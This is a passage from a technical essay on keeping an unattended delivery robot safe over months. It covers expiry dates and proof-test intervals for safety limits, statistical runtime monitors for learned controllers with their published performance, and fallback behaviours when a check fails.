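A limit with no margin begins to go out of date on the first day. A limit that reduces speed by 6% stays valid for about 43 days, while a single limit that stays valid for all 150 days reduces speed by 27%.

Rechecking friction three times over the 150 days recovers about three quarters of the speed lost under the single winter limit. If the cart measures friction every 43 days and its limit allows for a further drop of 0.1 each time, but not below 0.25, the limit averages 2.87 metres per second. With exact friction measurements every day, it would average 2.99.

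Measurement error shortens these intervals. If the summer estimate could be 0.03 too high, the limit calculated for μ = 0.5 is valid for only 30 days. Several kinds of drift can also use up the same margin. At 3.20 metres per second on dry summer concrete, the cart stops with 17 centimetres to spare, and a delay 0.05 seconds longer than expected uses up nearly all of it. The limit would then expire in less than a week instead of 43 days. The expiry date therefore has to allow for all the assumptions drifting together, because a date calculated for each one separately would be too late.

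*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) has a more formal version of this trade. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, tries out settings on a system whose safety limits change over time. It estimates the safety of each setting from noisy measurements. It then uses time Lipschitz constants, which are upper bounds on how fast a quantity can change, to carry its set of safe settings from one time step to the next. If a setting clears its limit by 5 units and the clearance can't shrink by more than 1 unit a day, the setting stays safe for five days without a new measurement. The algorithm needs some safe settings to start from, and someone has to supply the bounds. For the cart, the equivalent bound is r, and a cart that has only worked in summer has no winter data to estimate it from.

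Some assumptions should expire with use as well as time. Tyres wear with distance and brake pads with the number of stops, so the record may need an expiry point in kilometres or stops as well as a date, whichever comes first. Some events should end the limit's validity immediately. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software updates, sensor replacement, new tools or loads, new tasks and safety incidents among the changes that can invalidate a safety claim. After each of these, the framework requires the operator to repeat only the tests that the change affects, not to reassess the whole machine. Good records make those tests easy to find. For example, a new camera affects the sensing and timing rows of the cart's record, but the July friction tests remain valid unless they relied on the old camera.

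An expiry date also helps with limits that are too tight. If the cart marks a coffee spill as forbidden and sets the entry to expire after a day, it has a reason to check the floor again. A rule from the owner, such as keeping off the rug, has no measurable drift rate, so its date should serve as a reminder to ask again. The cart should keep obeying the rule until somebody answers.

### A sudden change ignores the calendar

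Suppose the cart has the 43-day limit of 3.20 metres per second, and a hard frost on the tenth night cuts friction from 0.58 to 0.2. The next morning the cart needs 3.57 metres to stop from that speed, so the limit is unsafe more than a month before it expires. Even the cautious whole-winter limit of 2.48 metres per second fails, because the cart would need 2.31 metres to stop.

The team could plan for μ = 0.2 from the start, but an oil spill could take friction even lower. A margin protects against gradual drift because drift takes time to use it up. A sudden change can use it up overnight, and the calendar then only determines how long the cart runs before the next check. Choosing the checking interval therefore takes two calculations, one based on how fast drift shrinks the margin and the other on how often sudden breaks happen and how long each stays hidden. Measurement laboratories have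 a long-established practice for gradual drift, and operators of industrial safety equipment have one for hidden breaks.

### Recalibrating measuring instruments

A thermometer or balance can drift without any sign in its readings, so laboratories periodically calibrate their instruments by comparing them with a reference. Calibration measures the error, and correcting the instrument is a separate step called adjustment. Likewise, a braking test can show that the cart's limit is out of date without providing a safe replacement.

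The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publish joint guidance on how often to calibrate measuring instruments, numbered ILAC-G24/OIML D 10. The current edition, translated into Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), advises laboratories to estimate how long each instrument will probably stay within its permitted error. The estimate should consider factors such as wear and drift, how heavily the laboratory uses the instrument, its surroundings, and published data on similar devices. New instruments need more frequent calibration until a trend appears. The guidance recommends against fixed intervals unless a standard or a specified method requires one.

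The simplest way to revise an interval is the staircase method. In the 2007 edition of ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*, the laboratory lengthens the interval if the instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the maximum permitted error, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. The 2022 edition lets the laboratory choose the percentage.

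Suppose the cart follows this rule with a friction margin of 0.1 and a first interval of 30 days. Friction falls by 0.07, which is 70% of the margin, so the rule allows a longer interval. If the cart resets its margin and waits 45 days, friction falls by 0.105, and its limit is stale for about the last two days. The next check reveals the problem, and the rule shortens the interval. The staircase needs little effort and no model of the drift, but it finds the longest safe interval by occasionally exceeding it. A laboratory that discovers an instrument out of tolerance can withdraw its results and repeat the work, though ILAC and OIML warn against very long intervals because that can become unacceptably costly. A cart can't undo a collision, so it would need a stricter rule, such as never extending the interval beyond the time in which the fastest plausible drift would use up the margin.

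ILAC and OIML describe several alternatives. In one, the laboratory plots successive results over time on a control chart and calculates the interval from their drift and scatter. ILAC and OIML rate this method's reliability as high, but it takes a lot of effort and considerable knowledge of how the instrument varies. Laboratories can instead count hours of use, which suits instruments that wear mechanically but not those that deteriorate on the shelf.

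For a machine far from help, the most relevant method is probably what ILAC and OIML call a "black box", a portable device that checks a few critical quantities daily or even more often. The laboratory does a full calibration only when the device finds a problem. ILAC and OIML rate this method high on reliability and low on effort, and consider it well suited to instruments far from the laboratory. They warn that the device can miss faults in anything it doesn't measure, and that it can drift and needs its own recalibration interval. The cart's morning braking test has both weaknesses, because it doesn't check how far the camera can see and it depends on a speed sensor that may have drifted too.

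### Proof tests for hidden faults

An emergency shut-off valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody will know until it has to close. Operators therefore test such valves at intervals. The main international standard behind these proof tests is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the first part of the third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

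The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) derives the basic formula. Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant average rate of λ a year, and the operator tests every T years. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If both the faults and the tests are frequent enough to measure but λT is small, the fraction of time the equipment spends with a hidden fault is about

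λ × T/2.

Repair adds λ times the average repair time. If a fault is detected immediately, only the repair time counts. The probability that the equipment has a hidden fault rises steadily after each test and drops back at the next. Part 6 of the IEC standard shows this saw-tooth curve.

For the cart, the hidden fault is an assumption that has suddenly stopped being true. Once a check reveals it, the cart stops relying on the limit, so the time spent learning a new one counts as lost work, not as time with a stale constraint. The table assumes one such break a year and compares a check every 30 days, a daily check, and a 30-day check combined with a monitor. The monitor is software that looks for broken assumptions between checks and detects 90% of them within six hours. The last column assumes that someone steps in front of the cart once a week.

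| Checks | Share of the year with a stale limit | Time per year | Emergency stops under a stale limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 4.1% | 15 days | About 2 a year |
| Every day | 0.14% | 12 hours | 1 every 14 years |
| Every 30 days, plus the monitor | 0.47% | 41 hours | 1 every 4 years |

The breaks the monitor misses account for 36 of the 41 hours in the last row. They are only a tenth of all breaks, but each stays hidden for 15 days on average. Cutting the monitor's response time from six hours to a few minutes would lower the total only from 0.47% to 0.41%. Catching 99% of breaks, still within six hours, would lower it to 0.11%.

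*Partial Proof Testing Example*, published by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, gives a similar calculation for a valve. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years. The average probability that the valve won't work when needed is 0.032. A partial test every three months, which can find a little over half of the failures, lowers this to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would only lower it to 0.014, because the other failures would still go undetected until the shutdown.

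The last column of the cart's table shows a problem with borrowing this formula. HSE limits it to equipment that has to act no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval, since a test is meant to find a fault before a real emergency occurs. As a rule of thumb, the expected number of emergencies between tests should be far below one. With one emergency stop a week and a check every 30 days, the cart has about four. The 4.1% is still a fair estimate of the share of time the limit is stale, but it understates the danger because a real emergency will usually occur between a break and the next check. Even daily checks would leave an average of one emergency every seven intervals.

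The calculation so far also assumes that the periodic check finds every fault. A proof test's coverage is the share of hidden dangerous faults it can find, and *Safety*, an article on automation.com, describes coverage as a factor that engineers often misunderstand or overlook. If the cart's 30-day check finds only 90% of breaks and nobody visits for a year, the 10% it misses contribute about 5 percentage points. Without the monitor, the total is then about 8.7% instead of 4.1%.

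Better coverage can be hard to achieve. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption of perfect tests overly optimistic for many plants, because deliberately upsetting the process to test the safety equipment is often impractical or dangerous. Similarly, gentle braking shows only that the cart has enough friction for gentle braking. Measuring the limit requires braking hard enough to make the wheels slip, which would be reckless at full speed on an icy yard. From 1 metre per second, the cart stops in about 8 centimetres at μ = 0.6 and 20 centimetres at μ = 0.25, a difference it can measure safely. Unlike a wheel inspection on Mars, this test takes seconds, so daily friction checks are realistic. They still don't test the rest of the yard, the camera's range or how a full load behaves.

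### Unknown rates and shared causes

The λT/2 formula comes from engineered hardware that fails roughly at random. According to The 61508 Association, the accepted model assumes a constant failure rate throughout a component's useful life. Even for similar industrial components with databases of past failures, rates commonly vary by up to a factor of three in either direction because people install the components in different places. If the cart's one break a year is equally uncertain, the 4.1% could be anywhere from 1.4% to 12%.

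The cart's operators also have much less evidence than the operators of a standard valve. If breaks average one a year, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in the first six months, and even at three a year the chance is 22%. A short initial interval is therefore sensible, as ILAC and OIML recommend for new instruments. But several months without a problem would be weak grounds for lengthening it, especially if those months were all in summer.

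The rates also aren't constant. Friction in a real yard probably won't fall evenly for 150 days. It may barely change until the leaves come down and then fall sharply, so a rate estimated in September would set an expiry date far too late for November. Many of the sudden breaks are caused by people, who often work to schedules. If a contractor treats the yard surface on the second of every month and the cart checks its friction on the first, each change goes undetected for almost the whole interval instead of half of it. Moving the check to the third would solve this without adding any checks, provided that someone gives the cart the contractor's schedule.

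Shared causes are harder to deal with because they make the usual remedy, adding a second safeguard, less effective. Suppose the cart has two safeguards, each with one hidden break a year and its own 30-day check at a different time. If the breaks are independent, both safeguards are broken at once about 0.17% of the time. If one break in ten disables both, the figure rises to 0.55%, most of it from shared breaks. This is why the 61508 Association's formulas separate shared failures from independent ones. The association calls the fraction of failures that are shared the beta factor.

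For robots, a beta factor of one in ten may well be too low, because one cold night can make the yard slippery, mist the camera lens and slow the brakes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that apparently separate sensors may share a clock, a power supply, a calibration procedure or training data. Gao and colleagues list failures of sensing, modelling and timing among the causes that can disable a safeguard and its fallback together.

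Operators can use the constraint records to look for these connections before deployment. If the cart's speed limit and its emergency manoeuvre both list "friction is at least 0.5", a frost will disable both at once, so operators should count them as one safeguard. The search won't find a shared dependency that nobody wrote down, and by Li and colleagues' count, assumptions about sensing are among those people write down least often.

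## Monitor whether the constraint still holds

Between scheduled checks, a machine needs some way to detect that an assumption has failed. Counting violations, the obvious method, provides little information. Suppose the delivery cart works around the clock for 180 days, or 4,320 hours, without hitting anybody. If collisions happened at a constant average rate of R an hour, the chance of a clean record would be e^(−4,320R), which drops below 5% once R exceeds about one per 1,440 hours. At 95% confidence, six months without a collision therefore rule out only rates higher than about one every 60 days.

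Most of those hours didn't test the speed limit. If somebody steps in front of the cart once a week, it has made about 26 emergency stops in six months, and 26 successes out of 26 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11% per stop. Both bounds apply only to the conditions of those six months, which may not have included a frost.

### What to watch instead

Several other signals can change before anyone gets hurt.

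| Signal | Example for the cart | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | A hard stop takes 0.9 m instead of the predicted 0.7 m | Drift that affects only manoeuvres the cart hasn't made lately |
| Distance to the limit | h comes closer to zero on ordinary trips | An error in the friction value used to calculate h |
| Filter interventions | The safety filter brakes 40 times a day instead of 10 | The same error in the friction value |
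| Unusual inputs | The camera images show snow | Changes the camera can't see, such as worn brakes |
| Component health | The brakes run hot or the battery voltage sags | Healthy parts on a slippery floor |

Prediction error is the most direct signal, because it compares the model behind the limit with what the cart did. The distance to the limit, h, also becomes much more useful if the monitor compares its changes with the model's predictions. While the cart brakes as hard as it can, h should stay constant, since the distance to the shelf and the stopping distance shrink equally fast. If the true friction is 0.3 instead of 0.6, h falls at half the cart's speed, so the monitor can detect the error while h is still positive.

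A count of filter interventions is harder to interpret. The filter uses the learned friction value, so it starts braking at the same point on a slippery floor as on a dry one. A rising count may mean that the limit has become too tight for the job, or just that the warehouse is busier.

How unusual an input looks is an unreliable sign of whether it is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images by moving the digits sideways, blurring them, or drawing zigzags over them. Only the sideways shift consistently reduced the network's accuracy, although it looked less serious to a person than the other two. A monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar would raise many needless alarms, which is a serious problem if nobody is there to dismiss them.

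*Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, by Bohne and Kisliuk, describes software that monitors a farm robot's battery, sensors, position estimates and network connection. In ten simulated runs of about five hours each, 95.89% of its responses were as expected. It raised some false alarms about the robot's position and twice missed a disagreement between two estimates of the distance travelled. The team created the faults by sending messages on the channels the software reads, so the experiment covers only kinds of fault that someone had already thought of. Bohne and Kisliuk consider problems the robot never recognises the worst category, because it can neither solve them nor call for help.

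A robot arm controlled by a neural network may have no stopping-distance formula to check. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel that instead checks whether the network's successive plans agree with each other and uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. The video check can catch an arm that has stalled while still producing consistent plans.

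### Testing a learned barrier function during operation

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether a learned barrier function still fits the way a machine moves. Their function B runs in the opposite direction to h. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the permitted region, and low values are good. It also has to satisfy

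E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ B(x_t),

which means that the average value of B one step from now is no higher than its value now. If all of this holds, a machine starting in state x₀ stays in the permitted region forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). A starting value of 0.05 therefore gives at least a 95% chance.

Designers can build the first two properties into the function, but the inequality depends on how the machine actually moves. Worn brakes or a polished floor can make it false without any change to B.

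The monitor's hypothesis is that the inequality still holds, and it collects evidence against this during each run. At every step it calculates the change δ = B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t) and the factor 1 + λδ, where λ ≥ 0 is a weight that it fixes before the step. It multiplies the factors into a running product,

M_t = (1 + λ₀δ₁)(1 + λ₁δ₂) … (1 + λ_{t−1}δ_t),

starting from M₀ = 1, and raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If λ is 5 and B rises by 0.01 at every step, each factor is 1.05 and the product passes 20 after 62 steps.

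The threshold limits false alarms because M_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and keeps betting that B will rise. While the inequality holds, B doesn't rise on average, so no choice of stakes makes an average profit. If the gambler stops on reaching £20, and the probability of reaching it is p, the average final sum is at least £20p. That average can't exceed the original £1, so p is at most 1/20. Ville's inequality (1939) gives the general result that the chance of M_t ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the run lasts and however often the monitor checks.

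The weight λ affects how quickly the monitor detects a real problem. Cao and colleagues calculate it from recent changes in B, giving older changes less influence, and set it to zero when B has been falling. They also cap it at 1/B(x_t). Since B can't drop below zero, this cap keeps every factor nonnegative, which is necessary for the gambler argument.

The hypothesis is one-sided, so the monitor can't detect that a limit has become too tight. If the floor becomes less slippery, for example, B falls faster than before and the monitor collects no evidence. The monitor also tests the inequality only in states the machine visits. An alarm is evidence that the barrier function no longer fits, but a machine can approach danger without triggering one.

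### How well the monitor worked

Cao and colleagues first ran small simulated systems 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states, for up to 400 steps per run. With α = 0.05 and a constant threshold of 20, two valid barrier functions produced very few false alarms. In one system, the worst starting state had a false alarm rate of 0.9%, and the other system had no false alarms.

They then tested the monitor on two invalid functions. One had been valid until the team added a disturbance at step 100, and the other was a neural network that had been wrong from the start. For these tests the threshold began higher and fell to 20 by the end of the run, which keeps the 5% guarantee but makes early alarms harder to trigger. In each system, nearly 80% of starting states had an alarm rate above 5%. That is strong evidence of an invalid function when someone can repeat a run 1,000 times, but a deployed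 machine makes each run only once. The monitor raised an alarm in only about 47% of individual runs in each system.

Monitoring only B's growth since the start of the run did worse overall. It gives the same false-alarm guarantee, but alarm rates exceeded 5% for only 18% of starting states in the disturbed system and 24% in the other system. But it reacted faster when B started very small, and from the worst starting state in the disturbed system it raised an alarm every time, compared with 81.5% of the time for the adaptive monitor.

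An alarm doesn't necessarily mean that harm would have followed. In the disturbed system, no run left the permitted region. In the other system, 43% of runs left it, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

The largest test used a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, including commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees and a steady push on the hand of 10 or 25 newtons. They ran each fault 30 times and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. After an alarm, the brakes locked the arm.

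| Outcome in 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83 (46.11%) | 19 (10.56%) | 1 (0.56%) |
| Task completed | 12 (6.67%) | 10 (5.56%) | 101 (56.11%) |
| Alarm raised | 137 (76.11%) | 137 (76.11%) | 33 (18.33%) |

Stopping prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs and reduced completed tasks from 12 to 10. The drop was small because the faults had already ruined nearly every run. All 12 tasks completed without the stop were under the gentle 10-newton push, which never moved the arm out of the box. In those runs, the stop prevented no unsafe exits and interrupted two tasks that would have succeeded.

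The good result also depended on a sensitive setting. The team chose α = 0.1 and a threshold that started low, which raised the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate to about 27% per run. A constant threshold kept the limit at 10%, but 40 runs were unsafe instead of 19. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without a fault, but that is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

Some failures were too fast for any of these settings, because a monitor that accumulates evidence needs time to do so. The arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds, under the strong push on the drawer task and two of the rotations on the bowl task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a network that forecasts the consequences of a proposed action and estimates the risk before the robot carries it out. The network learns from earlier successes and failures,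 so an unfamiliar fault could make the forecast wrong as well.

The arm's barrier function used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these with cameras and other sensors, and errors in the estimates would change the function's value even if the arm moved normally.

The last column of the table shows the results after Cao and colleagues used data from three extra runs of each faulty task to correct the network's commands. They applied a simple formula to the network's output and left the network itself unchanged. The correction worked very well overall, but stopping the extra runs early left less data to learn from. On the bowl task under the two largest rotations, only 1 of 20 corrected runs succeeded. With a constant threshold, the alarms came later, the extra runs lasted longer, and 16 of 20 corrected runs succeeded.

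The team retrained the barrier function in the smaller systems, and also retrained the controller in the system with the neural network. Alarms stopped in both. In the neural network system, unsafe runs fell from 42.88% to 0.04%, but the remaining unsafe runs, about 400 in a million, triggered no alarms.

### False alarms over six months

Cao and colleagues' guarantee covers one run, after which the monitor restarts at M = 1. If each day of the cart's operation is a separate run and α = 0.05, the expected number of false alarms over 180 days can be as high as nine. If the days are independent and each has the full 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is almost certain.

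To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% for the whole deployment, the operator has to divide that 5% among the days. Equal shares raise the threshold from 20 to 3,600, so if the evidence grows by 5% a step, detection takes 168 steps instead of 62. Equal shares also require the operator to know how long the deployment will last. The other two divisions in the table work for a deployment of any length, but their thresholds keep rising.

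| Allowance for false alarms | Threshold on day 1 | Threshold on day 180 | Steps to detect on day 1 | Steps to detect on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every day | 20 | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.05 in equal shares over 180 days | 3,600 | 3,600 | 168 | 168 |
| 0.05 in total, with shares shrinking as 1/day² | 33 | 1.1 million | 72 | 285 |
| 0.05 in total, with the share halving every day | 40 | 3 × 10⁵⁵ | 76 | 2,619 |

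The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, so a threshold 180 times higher makes the delay less than three times longer. At 20 steps a second, the robot arm's delay would grow from about three seconds to more than eight. That hardly matters for a floor that wears out over a season, but it is too slow for an arm that can leave its box in two seconds.

How strict the monitor should be depends on what an alarm triggers. Nine false alarms in six months cause little disruption if each one leads to a ten-second braking test, but if an alarm shuts the cart down until somebody visits, the first false one could end the deployment.

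### Cumulative sums

A much older method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − m − k),

where z_t is the latest reading, m is its normal average and k is a small allowance for noise. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold.

Suppose z_t is how many centimetres the cart overshoots its predicted stopping point, with m = 0, k = 1 and a threshold of 10. If every stop is 3 centimetres too long, the total grows by 2 each time and passes 10 at the sixth stop. Because the total can't go below zero, months of good stops don't delay the alarm. But if stops are only half a centimetre too long, the total stays near zero indefinitely.

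Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, applied CUSUM to robots controlled by neural networks. Their reading z_t measures how sharply the network's calculation bends as it turns random noise into an action, since the path is nearly straight when the network's uncertainty is low. They set the threshold from 50 successful runs, aiming for false alarms in 10% of such runs. The monitor detected between 40% and 87% of failures across eight combinations of network and simulated tasks, and 94% on a real two-armed robot sorting medical supplies. For the real robot, they had only eight successful runs to set the threshold, which is too few to establish a 10% false-alarm rate precisely.

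The method can also help locate a fault. When an operator covered the camera on the robot's left wrist, the left arm's total crossed its threshold 1.2 seconds later, while the right arm's took 16.5 seconds. The method is much worse at catching confident mistakes. In one run the robot turned on one burner when it should have turned off another, and the reading stayed low throughout.

CUSUM lacks the guarantee that Cao and colleagues get from Ville's inequality. Its false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, which Rao and colleagues chose using runs from a particular period. If normal behaviour changes, that threshold may no longer be right.

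### Conformal failure detectors

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past examples without assuming a particular distribution. In a simple version, an engineer collects 99 successful runs, records the highest anomaly score in each, and sets the threshold so that 90 of the runs stay below it. A new successful run from the same conditions will then stay below the threshold with at least 90% probability.

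Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, use a version in which the threshold varies during the run. Their method needs only successful examples, which is an advantage because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Its best scores on real robots averaged about 74% accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally.

The guarantee covers one run at a time. A robot that does 20 jobs a day does 3,600 in 180 days, and a 10% false-alarm rate would allow 360 false alarms.

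Changed conditions can make false alarms much more common. Xu and colleagues tested a robot folding a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula nearby, and cleaning a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. With thresholds from the original conditions, several detectors flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Some of those successful runs were slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should have counted as failures. New thresholds for each setting helped, but setting them required successful runs in that setting and someone to confirm that the runs had succeeded.

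Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found a similar problem when they changed objects, lighting and instructions. They compared detectors by F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. On one real robot policy, an existing conformal detector scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. When they added altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, the score rose to 0.54, still below 0.73. On a second real policy, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Altered examples can prepare a detector for changes that engineers expect, but they are less likely to help with changes nobody thought of.

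Rao and colleagues point out another difficulty with thresholds that vary over time. Successful runs end when the job is done, while failing runs continue until a time limit. To line them up, engineers usually extend each successful run by repeating its last score, so the late part of the threshold reflects those repeated scores instead of actual behaviour. A patrol robot that never finishes its job has no natural endpoint to line up.

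Published detection times can also mislead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a good monitor as one with few false alarms and a short average detection time, but that average includes only the failures the monitor catches. A monitor that misses every difficult failure can therefore look fast.

### Testing whether a change is harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas ask whether a change has made performance worse by more than an acceptable amount. For the cart, each hard stop could score 1 if it is longer than predicted and 0 otherwise. The average score is the risk. Their test calculates an upper confidence bound U on the risk under the original conditions and a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment, and raises an alarm when

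L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

The lower bound has to be valid at every moment simultaneously. An ordinary 90% confidence bound has a 10% chance of being wrong if calculated once, but a monitor that recalculates it after every reading has many chances to be wrong. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, the false-alarm rate soon rose above 10% with an ordinary bound but stayed below 10% with the bound they recommend. Dividing the 10% among all the checks also works, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

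Averaging since deployment delays the alarm when a problem begins after a long good record. Suppose that for 180 days 1% of the cart's stops are too long, and then the rate jumps to 20%. If the operator tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, the average doesn't pass 6% until the 65th day after the jump, even with exact measurements of every rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every reading and raise an alarm as soon as any test detects a change. The average time between false alarms is then at least 1/δ readings, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. This is a convenient way to limit false alarms when nobody knows how long a deployment will last. For a monitor that takes 20 readings a second, allowing one false alarm every 180 days on average means setting δ to about one in 311 million. If evidence grows by 5% per reading, as in the earlier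 example, detection takes 401 readings, or about 20 seconds.

The test needs labels (true outcomes) for at least some of the readings. The cart gets a label whenever it brakes hard, but not when its camera misses somebody standing at the side of the yard, unless another sensor or a person detects the miss.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts when the first is likely to be wrong. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it can usually separate large errors from small ones. In tests on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but a suitable threshold still picked out between 40% and 90% of the large ones. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the second model doesn't start flagging more good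 predictions as bad after conditions change, which the machine can't check without labels.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk by combining a few true labels with many predicted ones. Suppose a camera model estimates that 2% of the cart's ordinary stops would have been too long under hard braking. In the morning braking tests, the same model predicts 1% but the true figure is 5%. The method adds this difference of 4 percentage points to the original 2% and estimates a risk of 6%. Its false-alarm guarantee holds even if the camera model is poor, but the estimate is then less precise. This is probably the more practical option for an unattended machine that can run a small test every day. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications,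 so there is no evidence yet from a robot.

### Slow drift and stale monitors

Small changes take longest to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for its method, the expected delay is longer when the change increases the average error less.

A monitor can miss slow drift if it keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the cart compares each day's friction with the average of the previous 30 days and raises an alarm if it is at least 0.05 lower. If friction falls at the same steady rate as in the earlier yard example, each measurement is only about 0.036 below the recent average, and the alarm never goes off. Comparing each measurement with the original 0.6 would raise an alarm on day 22. The moving average is still useful for detecting a sudden frost, so the cart should make both comparisons.

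Cao and colleagues' monitor avoids part of this problem because its hypothesis about B stays fixed and only the weight λ depends on recent data. Some forgetting even helps. When the team gave all past changes equal influence, an early fall in B masked a later rise, and the monitor raised far fewer alarms. But forgetting too quickly also reduced detection in one of the two systems.

The daily restart is more of a problem for slow drift. If the evidence doubles each day, it never reaches 20 before the monitor resets it to 1. If it carried over from day to day, it would reach 32 on the fifth day. The gambler argument still applies to a product that runs for the whole deployment, provided the same hypothesis holds every day, so a threshold of 20 would limit the chance of any false alarm in six months to 5%. But unsuccessful bets during the healthy months could leave the product far below 1 when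 a fault begins, and it would first have to recover. Cao and colleagues mention combining evidence across runs but didn't test it.

The monitor can also go out of date. A conformal threshold depends on the conditions under which engineers collected the successful runs, and a model that predicts errors depends on its training data. Even the test on B, which needs no calibration runs, uses the same sensors as the barrier function, so a drifting speed sensor can distort both.

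Each monitor therefore needs its own constraint record, expiry date and proof test. Injected faults like those in Bohne and Kisliuk's simulation could be used to test the monitor during a deployment. For example, the cart could add a small false delay to its logged braking times once a week and check that the timing monitor raises an alarm. That would show whether the software still responds, but testing the speed sensor would require an independent measurement, such as timing the cart between two fixed posts.

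## Decide what the machine does when a check fails and nobody is there

When a monitor raises an alarm or a constraint expires without a fresh check, an unattended machine can't trust the constraint and needs a fallback, meaning a restricted behaviour to use in the meantime. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that in many designs the fallback is to halt or do something equally simple. Halting at every alarm would soon end an unattended deployment, so the machine also needs milder options.

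### Five responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What the delivery cart does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | Recalculates its speed limit for a friction of 0.4 instead of 0.5 | The formula behind the limit, the brakes, and the detection of people |
| Shrink the area or the speed | Avoids the north corner, or crawls at 1 m/s everywhere | The position estimate for a smaller area, the speed sensor for a lower speed, and the detection of people and the brakes for both |
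| Switch to a simpler verified controller | Replaces its learned driving software with a short program that follows a painted line and brakes for obstacles | The switch, and every sensor and brake that the simple program uses |
| Retreat | Drives back to its dock | A safe route, a position estimate and enough charge |
| Stop and wait for contact | Parks out of the way and sends a message | Brakes that hold, power for the radio, and somebody to answer |

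Widening the margin makes sense only if the possible error in the cart's limit is roughly known. If friction might be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6, slowing to a crawl is better because the exact value then matters much less. At 1 metre per second, the cart can stop within 2.0 metres even if friction is only 0.03, which is lower than typical values for rubber on ice. But a crawling cart can still hit somebody if its camera no longer detects people.

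The cart can retreat only while it has enough energy for the trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a filter that checks whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission and whether the vehicle can still avoid restricted areas. Before accepting each job, the cart could similarly check whether the job would leave enough energy to return home at crawling speed.

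Stopping gives up the most work, but it isn't always the safest choice. Locking the brakes suited the simulated robot arm in the monitoring experiment, because a locked arm stays put. A ship that stops its engine in a busy channel drifts with the wind and current and can't steer out of the way. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so the fallback in Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground, is to roll and pull up, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes.

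A machine can also stop too late. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) simulates an insulin pump whose strongest safety measure is to switch off. Switching off doesn't remove insulin already in the patient's body, so the pump has to stop before the dose becomes excessive.

A parked robot may also run out of power or get too cold. Suppose the cart has 500 watt-hours left. Its computer and sensors draw 25 watts, so it can wait 20 hours. If it shuts down everything except a 1-watt radio, it can wait about three weeks. A 20-watt battery heater for frosty nights would cut that to about a day if it ran continuously. A cart that expects no visit for a month should therefore retreat to its dock while it still can.

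### The Simplex design

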